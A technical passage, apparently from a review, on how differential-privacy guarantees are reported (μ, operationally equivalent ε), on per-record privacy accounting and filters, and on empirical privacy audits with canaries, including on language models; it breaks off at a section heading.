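Every mechanism with pure ε-differential privacy also has a finite μ, equal to −2Φ⁻¹(1/(e^ε + 1)), which is 1.23 at ε = 1. For that ε, the Gaussian curve touches the curve of randomised response where the two error rates are equal, and lies below it almost everywhere else. The regret is 0.058. At a false-positive rate of 1%, randomised response allows a true-positive rate of 2.7%, while μ = 1.23 allows 13.7%.

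**Report-noisy-max** adds noise to each candidate's score and publishes only which candidate has the highest noisy score. It is a component of PATE, which trains a model on the noisy votes of other models. Nobody has found a general formula for report-noisy-max's trade-off curve or privacy profile, so there is no general way to find its smallest μ.

If we know only one (ε, δ) pair for a mechanism, and δ is above zero, we can't derive a finite μ from that pair. The pair allows some detections at a false-positive rate of zero, which a Gaussian curve with finite μ rules out.

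For all of these, authors have to go back to the older formats, as Gomez and colleagues themselves advise.

In *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!*, a plain-language account of the proposal, Kulynych points out that μ sometimes describes DP-SGD more precisely than ε describes the Laplace mechanism, the textbook example of pure differential privacy. The regret of reporting ε for Laplace noise with ε = 1 is 3.4%, while the regret of reporting μ for the CIFAR-10 run is 0.1%.

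### Two objections

Some researchers object that Gaussian differential privacy holds only in the limit of infinitely many steps. The objection has its roots in early work on the idea. In 2020 Zhiqi Bu and colleagues used the limit theorem of Dong and colleagues to derive a formula for DP-SGD:

μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)),

where q is the sampling rate and T the number of steps. Sivakanth Gopi and colleagues later showed that this approximation can understate ε, which makes it unsafe as a guarantee.

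Gomez and colleagues reply that the problem was the approximation, not the definition. They derive μ from the curve computed for the actual, finite run. For the CIFAR-10 run, the formula gives 1.563 and the numerical procedure gives 1.57. The difference is tiny, but it means the formula understates the privacy loss, and the gap can be larger in shorter runs.

The other objection is that a report of μ and regret has two parameters, just like (ε, δ). The reply is that ε can't be interpreted without δ, whereas μ is a valid limit on every attacker whatever the regret. The regret only indicates how much stronger the real protection might be, and is not a probability of failure.

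This reply is convincing about validity but less so about comparison. Gomez and colleagues add that values of μ are directly comparable across all mechanisms, regardless of regret. However, readers can directly compare only the bounds. When the regret is high, a mechanism with a larger μ may still protect people better against some attackers, as the Laplace noise example below shows.

### Choosing a value of μ

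Researchers have started to use the format. *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent* (2026), which protects whole nodes of a graph, states its guarantees in μ, as does the work on the tabular foundation model. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) follows Gomez and colleagues, and also estimates μ for models trained without differential privacy to measure how much they memorise. These papers are still exceptions. In June 2026, Kulynych and Honkela wrote that authors almost always report final guarantees as (ε, δ).

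One obstacle to reporting μ is that people have an intuition for ε but not for μ. Gomez and colleagues show how to convert an already reported (ε, δ) pair to μ, assuming a Gaussian mechanism that only just satisfies the pair.

| ε | μ if δ = 10⁻⁵ | μ if δ = 10⁻⁶ | μ if δ = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1.67 | 1.53 | 1.26 |
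| 10 | 2.00 | 1.85 | 1.54 |

Kulynych and Honkela address the harder question of how large μ should be when an organisation has no (ε, δ) pair to start from. Because recommendations already exist for pure ε, the two look for the μ that carries the same risk as a given pure ε. The answer depends on the measure of risk, and they tried three.

The first is the ratio TPR/FPR, which pure differential privacy limits to e^ε. At a low false-positive rate α, Gaussian noise reaches the same ratio when

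μ = Φ⁻¹(e^ε · α) − Φ⁻¹(α).

The second measure is precision, TPR/(TPR + FPR), the chance that a person the attacker labels "in" really is a member if members and outsiders are equally common. Pure differential privacy limits it to e^ε/(e^ε + 1), or 73% at ε = 1. Gaussian noise allows higher precision when the attacker tries to detect fewer members, so the match depends on a chosen true-positive rate. The third measure is the usual ε at a fixed δ, as in the conversion table above. The first two measures give these values for ε = 1.

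| Rate at which the match holds | μ from matching TPR/FPR at that FPR | μ from matching precision at that TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 0.01% | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 0.001% | 0.23 | 0.22 |

They draw two rules from such tables. Setting μ = ε/5 is a conservative choice for general use, and μ = ε/3 is enough where an organisation can ignore low-probability events. At ε = 1, the first rule gives μ = 0.2, which is below every value in the table. The second gives μ = 0.33, which suits attackers with false-positive rates of roughly 0.1% to 1% or higher.

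The first rule is not always conservative. At ε = 2 it gives μ = 0.40, while matching the usual ε at δ = 10⁻⁸ gives a stricter μ = 0.38. The rule also reduces accuracy because it requires more noise. Pure differential privacy with ε = 1 allows an attacker an advantage of up to 46 percentage points, while μ = 0.2 allows up to 8. An agency that replaces a limit of ε = 1 with μ = 0.2 therefore makes its policy far stricter against ordinary attacks in order to match the old limit on very rare ones. Whether that is worth the extra noise depends on which attacks the agency fears.

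### Keeping the ε scale

Terada and colleagues take the opposite route. They keep ε, because existing guidance and past comparisons use it, and change what it stands for. Their operationally equivalent ε is the smallest pure-DP ε that gives the same limit on the true-positive rate at a stated false-positive rate. If a mechanism limits the true-positive rate to TPR at the false-positive rate α, then

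ε_α = max{ln(TPR/α), ln((1 − α)/(1 − TPR))}.

The two logarithms come from solving the two inequalities of pure differential privacy for ε. The larger one applies, since both inequalities must hold.

At a false-positive rate of 5%, the highest possible true-positive rate for the μ = 1 mechanism is 25.95%. The logarithms are ln(0.2595/0.05) = 1.65 and ln(0.95/0.7405) = 0.25, and ε_0.05 is the larger, 1.65. ε_α is 2.22 at a false-positive rate of 1% and 1.36 at 10%. Its lowest value is 0.81, at 31%, where the false-positive and false-negative rates are equal. This mechanism is conventionally reported as ε = 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

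Since the result depends on the false-positive rate α, Terada and colleagues suggest reporting its range over an interval of α. For the μ = 1 mechanism with α between 1% and 10%, the reported range would be 1.36 to 2.22. They prove that the highest value occurs at one end of the interval. The lowest occurs where the two error rates are equal, if the interval contains that point, and otherwise at one of the ends. An author therefore can't pick flattering points within the interval, but she still chooses the interval.

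They also argue that choosing α is better than choosing δ, because α is the share of false alarms an attacker will accept, which people can discuss. For the Gaussian mechanism they compare with Laplace noise, the conventional ε rises from 3.31 to 5.43 as δ falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁴, while ε_0.01 stays at 1.66.

A mechanism with ε_0.05 = 1.65 does not satisfy pure differential privacy with ε = 1.65, but a reader who sees "ε = 1.65" without the 5% will take it for that much stronger guarantee. For Gaussian noise, the value keeps growing as the false-positive rate falls, and for the μ = 1 mechanism it reaches 4.0 at a rate of one in 100,000. Like other risk figures, these values cannot be added across releases, so Terada and colleagues advise authors to publish the original guarantee, such as ρ or μ, next to the range.

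### Laplace and Gaussian noise in opposite orders

Reporting μ reverses the earlier comparison of Laplace and Gaussian noise, both with a variance of 2. The (ε, δ) pairs made Laplace look much more private, but μ is 1.03 for the Laplace mechanism and 0.71 for the Gaussian mechanism, which makes Gaussian look more private.

The value for the Gaussian mechanism is exact, since μ is the sensitivity divided by σ, or 1/√2. The value for Laplace is an upper bound. The highest true-positive rate against the Laplace mechanism is

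- e · FPR, for false-positive rates up to 18.4%
- 1 − 0.092/FPR, between 18.4% and 50%
- 1 − (1 − FPR)/e, above 50%.

The two error rates are equal at 30.3%. On a Gaussian curve they are equal at Φ(−μ/2), which must be at most 30.3% for the curve to be a valid bound, so μ must be at least 1.03. Terada and colleagues prove that μ = 1.03 is also enough at every other point.

| False-positive rate | Laplace, true maximum TPR | Laplace, limit from μ = 1.03 | Gaussian, true maximum TPR | ε_α, Laplace | ε_α, Gaussian |
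|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 9.7% | 5.3% | 1.00 | 1.66 |
| 5% | 13.6% | 26.9% | 17.4% | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 27.2% | 40.1% | 28.3% | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 25% | 63.2% | 63.9% | 51.3% | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 81.6% | 84.9% | 76.0% | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The true curves cross at false-positive rates of about 11% and 69%, and Gaussian noise protects better only between those rates, so neither ranking is right throughout. The (ε, δ) pair gives the wrong order in that range, and μ gives the wrong order at the low rates, where it exaggerates the leakage of Laplace noise. The operationally equivalent ε gives the right order in every row because it only converts the true maximum to another scale.

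One could instead choose a better pair at each false-positive rate. For the Gaussian mechanism at a rate of 50%, the pair (0.25, 0.19) gives the exact limit. But this ε of 0.25 is not comparable with the Laplace mechanism's ε of 1, because δ accounts for so much of the leakage. A pure ε of 0.74 gives the same limit.

The example is a weaker objection to Gomez and colleagues' proposal than it first seems. Reporting μ = 1.03 for the Laplace mechanism has a regret of about 3.7%, nearly four times their threshold, so their procedure would flag it and lead the author to report ε = 1 as well. Their summary misleads only if someone skips the check or quotes the two values of μ without it, but both will happen because the check is optional.

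The same numbers show a weakness of regret as a score. For the Laplace mechanism, regret is nearly the same for ε = 1 (3.4%) and μ = 1.03 (3.7%). But at a false-positive rate of 1%, ε = 1 gives the exact limit on an attacker's true-positive rate, 2.7%, while μ = 1.03 gives 9.7%. Regret is largest where an attacker makes many errors of both kinds, and it barely reflects differences at the low false-positive rates that attack researchers now consider most important.

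The choice of format also affects how much noise people add. Suppose a team compares the accuracy of Gaussian noise with that of Laplace noise at ε = 1, which has a standard deviation of 1.41. Matching the Gaussian mechanism to ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁹ requires μ = 0.18 and a standard deviation of about 5.5, so Gaussian noise looks four times worse. Matching the two mechanisms at a false-positive rate of 5% requires μ = 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 1.8. Terada and colleagues point out that published comparisons have used the first method, so part of Gaussian noise's apparent loss of accuracy came from the conversion.

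## Per-example accounting: how much each record is exposed

All the formats described so far, including μ, give a worst case over every possible dataset and record. The record that determines the figure may not be in the data. A patient whose records helped train a model gets the same figure as everyone else, and it may greatly overstate her privacy loss. Per-example accounting addresses this by computing a separate privacy loss for each record.

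### One person in one dataset

Wang (2017), in *Per-instance Differential Privacy*, defined the basic measure of a person's exposure in a given dataset. An algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-per-instance differential privacy for that dataset and person if the usual inequalities hold, in both directions, between the dataset with the person and the same dataset without her. Ordinary differential privacy requires this for every dataset and every person, so its ε is the largest of the per-instance values.

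Wang considers this maximum a crude bound in many cases. An algorithm designed for a worst-case ε of 10 might have a loss of only 0.1 on a particular dataset. The size of the gap depends on the query. A count falls by exactly 1 when someone it includes leaves the dataset, whatever the other records are, so the worst-case ε describes that person accurately. By contrast, Feldman and Zrnic (2020) point out in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* that the average income in a neighbourhood hardly changes when a resident who earns close to the average leaves.

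Feldman and Zrnic use a slightly stricter definition. They fix only the person's record and take the worst case over all datasets that contain it, so their figure does not depend on the other records. For a sum with Gaussian noise, their definition and Wang's give the same value.

### How gradients determine a record's loss

In private training, including a record shifts each step's noisy sum by that record's clipped gradient. The record's privacy loss at that step therefore depends only on the length of its clipped gradient relative to the noise. Standard accounting assumes that every gradient is as long as the clipping bound allows.

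Suppose a model trains for 400 steps on the full dataset, with a clipping bound of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 20. Record A is an unusual case that the model never learns, so its gradient reaches the bound at every step. Record B is typical. Its gradient has length 1 for the first 40 steps, then the model fits it well and the length drops to 0.2. The μ of a step is the gradient's length divided by 20, and the squares of μ add up over the steps:

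- Record A: 400 × 0.05² = 1, so μ = 1.
- Record B: 40 × 0.05² + 360 × 0.01² = 0.136, so μ ≈ 0.37.

At δ = 10⁻⁵, these values correspond to ε ≈ 4.4 for A and 1.4 for B. An attacker with a false-positive rate of 1% detects A at most 9.2% of the time and B at most 2.5%. Almost three quarters of B's total privacy loss comes from the first 40 steps.

Random batches change the formula, but records with smaller gradients are still less exposed. In the DP-SGD run from the first section (q = 0.01, σ = 4), a step's Rényi divergence at order 2 is about 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ for a clipped gradient and 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for a gradient one-fifth as long.

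### Why an adaptive budget needs a new proof

The calculation for record B treats its gradient lengths as known in advance. In real training, the gradient at step 41 depends on the model after 40 noisy steps, so it could be much longer on another run. The standard composition theorems do not cover this case because they require each step's privacy parameters to be fixed beforehand. Assuming the longest gradient that any possible model might produce would meet this requirement, but it would usually bring back the worst-case bound.

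When an analyst chooses parameters along the way, the total losses might understate the leakage, because the analyst could continue only on the runs where the early outputs happened to reveal a lot. To address this problem, Ryan Rogers and colleagues introduced the privacy filter in 2016, a rule that stops a computation before it exceeds a budget. Their filter for (ε, δ) was complicated and somewhat loose. Feldman and Zrnic proved that adding up the losses is enough for Rényi differential privacy, which bounds an average of probability ratios. If the total never exceeds a budget B on any run, the whole computation has a Rényi bound of B.

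Their proof follows one quantity through the computation:

1. Take the probability of the outputs so far with the record, divide it by their probability without the record, and raise the ratio to the order λ.
2. Divide the result by e^((λ−1)s), where s is the total loss spent so far. Before the first step this quantity equals 1.
3. At each step, the earlier outputs determine the loss r of the next step before the algorithm draws any new noise. The step can therefore multiply the ratio by at most e^((λ−1)r) on average. The division cancels exactly that factor, so the quantity never rises on average.
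4. At the end, its average is still at most 1. Since s is at most B, the average of the ratio is at most e^((λ−1)B), which means that the Rényi divergence is at most B.

The argument still holds if the analyst decides when to stop based on what she has seen, so she cannot exceed the budget by selecting the revealing runs.

### Dropping records that have spent their budget

An individual filter applies this rule to every record separately. Before each step, the algorithm calculates how much privacy loss the step would add for each record. It leaves out any record whose total would exceed the budget and trains on the rest. In the example above, with a budget of μ = 1, record A drops out after 400 steps. Record B has used 0.136 of its budget and uses 0.0001 per step, so it could stay for another 8,640 steps.

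Dropping a record does not protect it if the accounting uses Wang's definition, because its presence can affect other records' running totals, and so which of them are still active. Later outputs could then reveal the record even though the algorithm no longer uses it. Feldman and Zrnic therefore take the worst case over all datasets that contain the record, which makes each record's total independent of the other data, given the published outputs.

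They tested the filter on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, training on the full dataset at every step and averaging over ten runs at δ = 10⁻⁵. In one set of runs they tuned the clipping bound, and in another they set it 1.5 to 2 times too high.

| ε | Tuned, no filter | Tuned, with filter | Bound too high, no filter | Bound too high, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 93.3% | 93.6% | 84.5% | 92.3% |
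| 0.5 | 94.6% | 94.9% | 92.1% | 94.3% |
| 1.0 | 96.3% | 96.3% | 94.5% | 95.3% |

The gains in the tuned runs are smaller than the variation between runs. With a well-chosen clipping bound, the difficult images use up their budgets, so the filter can add little. The filter helps most when tuning is impractical, such as when human analysts choose the queries. It also works poorly with random batches, because the algorithm has to compute every record's gradient at every step to track how much budget each has used. *S-BDT* (2023) applies the same filter to boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees into one model, so that training can continue with the records that still have budget left.

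In *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Koskela, Tobaben and Honkela (2022) describe a filter that drops a record once the sum of its squared μ values would exceed a limit B². The ratio trick above does not work here, because δ(ε) for several steps is not a product of separate terms. They instead track the δ(ε) that would result if the record spent all its remaining budget in one final Gaussian step, and they show that this value never rises on average. The result is exact for Gaussian noise. In a setting from Feldman and Zrnic's experiments, it allows 495 steps, compared with 420 under Rényi accounting for the same ε. For random batches, whose curves are not Gaussian, they give only an approximate method.

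The filter still gives everyone the same formal guarantee, the budget. It uses the differences between records to allow longer training rather than to report lower privacy losses to individuals.

A single (ε, δ) pair is also an incomplete summary in systems that let people choose their own privacy budgets. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (2026) examines versions of DP-SGD that use the same noise for everyone and give each person a sampling rate that meets her chosen pair. That rate also depends on the pairs that other people choose. Two people with the same ε and δ can therefore have different privacy profiles, and one can be much more vulnerable than the other, although both guarantees are correct.

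Per-record limits also make reported budgets ambiguous. *From One Query to Many* (2026) surveys privacy for language models that answer questions using retrieved documents. A reported ε of 10 may be the loss from one answer, in which case the loss from 1,000 answers could reach 10,000 under basic composition. In other systems it is a cap on each document's total loss over all answers, or a loss that the system incurs only once. The survey concludes that an ε means little without the unit of privacy, the scope of the accounting and a definition of what the system releases.

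### Losses measured in trained models

Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated individual privacy losses without changing the training. They measured every record's gradient length a few times per pass through the data and reused it for the steps in between. They also rounded the lengths to multiples of 1% of the clipping bound, so they had to compute at most 100 different losses. The computation took under three seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with more than seven hours without rounding. For 1,000 records whose exact lengths they computed at every step, the estimates correlated above 0.99 with the true values.

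| Individual ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 1.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 7.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the maximum was 7.8 and about 35% of the images reached it, so the worst-case figure was a fair description of a large part of the data. On MNIST, only about 3% reached the maximum. Yu and colleagues suggest that on an easy task the model soon fits most examples, which shrinks those examples' gradients. The clipping bound also matters, since a higher bound lets the gradient lengths differ more.

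Records that the model fits badly lose more privacy. The correlation between a record's ε and the logarithm of its final training loss was above 0.9 on all the datasets.

These figures are weaker than ordinary guarantees. Yu and colleagues call them output-specific differential privacy because they treat the sequence of intermediate models as fixed, but those models are random and depend partly on the record. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *Gradients Look Alike* and offer a proof that avoids it. Their composition theorem bounds a record's total loss by a form of average of the per-step losses over the models that training tends to reach. They estimate these averages by repeating training several times.

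Thudi and colleagues also account for whether many other batches would produce nearly the same update, which gradient length does not measure. If many would, an attacker cannot tell whether a particular record caused the update. A record with a long gradient can therefore be well protected if the dataset has many similar records. For some records in common benchmark datasets, their analysis reduces ε by more than a factor of ten. Correctly classified records get better guarantees than misclassified ones, consistent with the pattern Yu and colleagues found.

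The improvement holds only for the dataset in question. Thudi and colleagues say that attacks on these records must fail if the attacker can observe only models trained on this dataset, with or without the record. An attacker who can choose the rest of the training data may still reach the worst-case limit.

### Unlearning

Individual losses are useful for unlearning, which means removing a record's influence from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Thudi and colleagues point out that a record with a very low loss may need no unlearning, because the model is already almost indistinguishable from one trained without it.

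For other records, Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, estimate how many extra steps of noisy training on the remaining data are needed to unlearn them. The Rényi divergence from a model retrained without the record shrinks exponentially with the number of extra steps, and the record's privacy loss bounds the divergence's starting value. The number of steps required therefore grows only with the logarithm of the loss, so a tenfold higher loss adds a fixed number of steps when that loss dominates the starting value. A small part of the divergence never disappears, because the original training stopped before it had fully settled.

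In experiments, the losses predicted how long unlearning took, both with noisy training and with ordinary fine-tuning, which adds no noise. The theorem covers only noisy training. For ordinary fine-tuning, the evidence is a correlation that held across several datasets and model designs.

### Who may see the figures

A record's loss depends on private data, so publishing it can undo the protection. Redberg and Wang (2021), in *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, show this with a simple count. They use the loss for the output that actually occurred, which is the logarithm of how much more or less likely that output is with the person than without her. For a count Q with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and a published output o, the loss of someone who is not in the data is

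loss = |2o − 2Q − 1| / (2σ²).

Suppose the true count Q is 100, σ = 5 and the published output is 103.7. An outsider who learns that her own loss is 0.128 can solve the equation for Q. The solutions are 100 and 106.4, and a count must be a whole number, so she learns the exact count that the noise was supposed to hide.

Wang therefore originally advised the organisation to keep the figures as a confidential certificate and not show them even to the people who contributed data. Researchers later found three ways to release some information about the figures.

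Under Feldman and Zrnic's definition, a person's total privacy loss depends only on her own record and on outputs that the mechanism has already published, so telling her the total reveals nothing more about anyone else. Yu and colleagues prove a similar result for their figures. The argument does not extend to losses that depend on the whole dataset, including those of Thudi and colleagues. Even where it holds, the figure remains sensitive for her, because a high value suggests to anyone else who sees it that her record is unusual.

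Redberg and Wang study models such as logistic regression, trained by adding a random term to the function being minimised. They derive a formula that can be published so that anyone, inside or outside the dataset, can enter their own data and get an upper bound on their privacy loss that holds with high probability. The simpler version uses only the published model, so it uses no extra privacy budget, and people who pool their answers learn nothing new about others. A more precise version also publishes noisy summaries of the data. They compared the two on data from 30,000 credit card clients with a total budget of ε = 1. The precise version tracked the true privacy losses from releasing the model much more closely, but it left only ε = 0.2 for training the model. Its advantage disappeared once they included the privacy loss from the summaries.

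Yu and colleagues released the average and several percentiles of the individual privacy losses with added noise, which used an additional ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. For MNIST, the published median was 0.436 (true value 0.431) and the 90th percentile was 1.65 (true value 1.68). The average error was about 1% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Publishing noisy aggregates like these is the most practical option for a public report.

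### Does a low typical loss excuse a high maximum?

Redberg and Wang note that useful models often need a large ε, but that an algorithm with a large ε may still protect the people actually in the dataset far better than its guarantee suggests. An organisation could use this argument to defend a model with a worst-case ε of 8 and a median per-record ε of 0.5. The defence is sound for people near the median but not for those at the maximum.

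The low figures are also less durable than the worst-case guarantee, which holds whatever other people do. Feldman and Zrnic warn that a bound on someone's individual loss is not by itself a formal guarantee, because it depends on the sensitive value of her record. When the loss depends on the whole dataset, a person's protection can come from others who resemble her, and it can weaken if they withdraw. Yu and colleagues mention that deletions may worsen the privacy of the people who remain, and that groups with high losses may ask for deletion more often, which would expose their remaining members further.

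The people with the highest ε also tend to be those for whom the model is least accurate, and they often, but not always, belong to a small group. Yu and colleagues compared groups within each dataset. On CIFAR-10, average ε was 44.2% higher for cat images, which had the lowest test accuracy, than for car images, which had the highest. Group size cannot explain this gap, because CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in each class. In a model that predicted gender from photographs of faces, average ε was 35.1% higher for the Asian group than for the Indian group. The Asian group had the lowest accuracy and was the smallest, with about 2,000 photographs. But the Indian group had the highest accuracy with only about 2,800, compared with 7,000 for the White group.

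*On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) reports that DP-SGD limits the differences in privacy risk between groups but does not remove them. The study found that groups that contributed more to the updates, relative to their size, leaked more.

Attempts to even out accuracy across groups tend to weaken privacy for the groups they are meant to help. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) traces unequal accuracy to clipping. Groups of different sizes have gradients of different average lengths, so a single clipping bound distorts some groups' gradients more than others. Its solution adapts the clipping to each group, which evens out the loss of accuracy but gives weaker privacy to the groups that private training had hurt most. Yu and colleagues expect the same problem from giving more weight to examples from groups that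 the model serves badly.

Filters have the opposite effect. Koskela and colleagues trained a model to predict 25 acute conditions from hospital records and compared five groups of 1,000 patients, defined by diagnosis. After filtering began, the groups' average ε values moved closer together, but the gaps in accuracy widened. The filter drops the difficult records first, so the model keeps learning only from those it already handles well. Both teams suggest collecting more data from the least protected groups. That could improve both accuracy and privacy, but it requires more people to join a dataset that currently protects people like them the least.

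A report can at least show the imbalance by giving the worst-case guarantee first, followed by percentiles of the individual losses and an average for each group. The smallest groups are the hardest to include. Suppose individual losses are at most 8 and the organisation allocates μ = 0.05 to publishing one group's average. The noise has a standard deviation of 160 divided by the size of the group. This is a negligible 0.03 for 5,000 people, but 3.2 for 50 people, so the published figure would give almost no information about the smaller group.

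## What attacks and audits measure

Every guarantee described so far is a proven upper bound on leakage. Researchers also estimate a lower bound by attacking a system and calculating how large ε must be to explain the attack's success rate. This is called a privacy audit. If a proof shows that ε is at most 8 and an audit shows that it is at least 5, the true value lies between 5 and 8. Auditors use the method to find bugs, to check whether a proof is tight, and, as *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) notes, to assess models that have no formal guarantee.

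### From an attack to a lower bound on ε

Most auditors plant a canary, a record they have designed to be easy to detect. The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Train many models on a dataset, and equally many on the same dataset plus the canary.
2. Give each model a score for how strongly it suggests that the canary was present. A common score is how well the model fits the canary.
3. Choose a threshold, answer "in" for every model that scores above it, and count the errors.
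4. Replace the false-positive rate (FPR) and the false-negative rate (FNR) with upper confidence limits, since luck can make an attack look better than it is. Auditors usually calculate these limits with the Clopper-Pearson method, an exact interval for a proportion.
5. Solve the (ε, δ) inequalities for ε, which gives

ε ≥ max{0, ln((1 − FNR − δ)/FPR), ln((1 − FPR − δ)/FNR)}.

Suppose an auditor tests Gaussian noise with μ = 1, whose usual ε is 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. She runs it 1,000 times with the canary and 1,000 times without, and answers "in" for 90 of the runs with it and 10 of the runs without it. Her true-positive rate is 9% at a false-positive rate of 1%, where the best possible attacker would reach 9.2%. With 95% confidence, the false-positive rate is at most 1.83% and the true-positive rate at least 7.3%, so ε is at least ln(0.073/0.0183) ≈ 1.4. More runs would narrow the intervals,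 but at this threshold the lower bound cannot exceed ln 9.2 ≈ 2.2. To reach 4.38, she would have to use the threshold at which the pair (4.38, 10⁻⁵) is exact, where the false-positive rate is about one in two million.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* by comparing the error rates with the Gaussian trade-off curve. The formula from the section on μ gives a lower bound on μ of Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR), with the same upper limits for the two rates. The counts above give μ ≥ 0.64, or ε ≥ 2.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and with unlimited runs the estimate of ε would reach 4.38. In one of their tests, an audit using the Gaussian curve needed 1,000 observations to reach the true value, compared with 100 million for an audit using the (ε, δ) pair.

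The number of runs also limits the lower bound on ε that an attack can establish. An attack that makes no mistakes in 200 runs with the canary and 200 without proves only that ε is at least 4.0. Proving that ε is at least 10 takes about 81,000 runs of each kind without a mistake.

### How the measurements approached the guarantee

Jayaraman and Evans's *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019) used membership inference to measure leakage from private training. The attacks had access only to the final model, and the estimates were far below the formal limits. The theoretical bound the paper cited on an attacker's advantage, e^ε − 1, was also loose, since it exceeds 100% once ε passes 0.69.

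Matthew Jagielski and colleagues obtained higher estimates in 2020 by planting canaries. One of their designs, ClipBKD, places the canary along the direction in which the training data vary least. In 2021 Nasr and colleagues got close to the accountant's ε, but only by letting the attacker choose the whole dataset. In the tightest case, the dataset contained only the canary. The attack also required thousands of training runs.

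The 2023 audit works on ordinary datasets. The attacker sees every update and inserts a canary gradient that is zero except in one position, where it equals the clipping bound. After each step she takes the dot product of the noisy gradient sum and the canary. The result, suitably scaled, is a draw from a normal distribution with mean 1 if the canary was in the batch and 0 if it was not. Every step therefore provides an observation, so two training runs are enough. Nasr and colleagues got estimates close to the formal ε and found bugs that earlier audits had missed. In most of these experiments they put the canary in every batch, which tests the clipping and the noise but not the batch sampling.

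Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that audits now come within about 30% of the formal ε in a wide range of settings, including some where the attacker sees only the final model. They also warn that such results usually rely on two shortcuts.

- **Choosing the threshold on the same runs that produce the estimate.** Nasr and colleagues admit that this is technically invalid, though common. When Modi and colleagues used separate runs instead, their lower bounds for DP-SGD were often looser by a factor of 3 to 10.
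- **Assuming a Gaussian curve.** DP-SGD's curve is not exactly Gaussian when batches are random, or when the attacker sees only the final model. The estimate can then exceed what the data prove.

### Audits with a single training run

Training hundreds of copies of a large model is too expensive for most organisations. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) that many canaries in one run can replace many runs. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes the procedure, in which the auditor puts a random half of the canaries into the training data, trains once, and guesses which ones she included.

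Under pure differential privacy, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). Suppose the auditor guesses only for the 100 canaries she is surest about and gets 90 right. The true success rate is then at least 83.6% with 95% confidence, so ε is at least ln(0.836/0.164) ≈ 1.6. She has to choose how many guesses to make, since more guesses include less certain ones and fewer guesses widen the confidence interval. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a software toolkit for audits, gives an example with artificial scores in which the estimate varied with the number of correct guesses and was highest, at 5.356, with 249.

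The guesses all depend on the same trained model, which makes the statistics harder. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) observes that the original evaluations were tight only for pure differential privacy, and presents a method that is tight for general guarantees. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) had decided against single-run audits because they were too loose for DP-SGD even with a powerful attacker. Later methods use more of the available information. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes audits that test the whole trade-off curve instead of one (ε, δ) pair, and its own method adds up the evidence about the canaries over the entire training run.

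Annamalai and colleagues show that an error is much easier to detect with the whole curve than with a single (ε, δ) pair. They trained an image classifier at a stated ε = 1, using a different sampling method from the one its accountant assumed. With 1,000 trained models, the measured error rates contradicted the accountant's full curve. Contradicting the pair (1, 10⁻⁵) took 10,000 models, and even then the violation appeared only at false-positive rates below 5%.

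An organisation may also want to audit a model that it has already released without planting canaries. It would have to compare training records with outside records, which may differ for reasons unrelated to training. The zero-run method corrects for that difference.

### Language models

Google researchers reported some of the strongest results on language models in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026). They fine-tuned Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, on the Enron email archive with 3,000 canaries inserted, and held out another 3,000 for comparison. A model wrote the canaries at a high "temperature" setting, which makes unusual wording more likely. The researchers measured the results with an estimate of μ. With this many canaries, the estimate can reach at most 7.17, which happens when the attacker correctly separates every inserted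 canary from every held-out one.

The model-written canaries gave the highest estimates. Random token strings, which look like the most extreme outliers, often gave weak results because the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, which had too little capacity to memorise noise. In a smaller model, training all the parameters made random canaries perfectly detectable.

The researchers also trained the smaller model, which has 1 billion parameters, with differential privacy. They added very little noise, with a noise multiplier of 1/256, and trained until the model was about as good as one trained without privacy. The formal guarantee was μ ≈ 13,000, or about 572 under the more realistic assumption that each example appeared in five batches. Neither guarantee meaningfully limits an attacker. Yet every older type of canary gave an estimate below μ = 1.35, the level at which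 an attacker detects 75% of members at a false-positive rate of 25%. The new canaries gave estimates above that level.

Releasing only text that the model generates reduces the leakage but does not remove it. The researchers fine-tuned a second model on 100,000 generated emails and attacked it. They could still identify canaries from the original training data and sometimes reconstruct their endings.

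### Why attacks on ordinary data find so little

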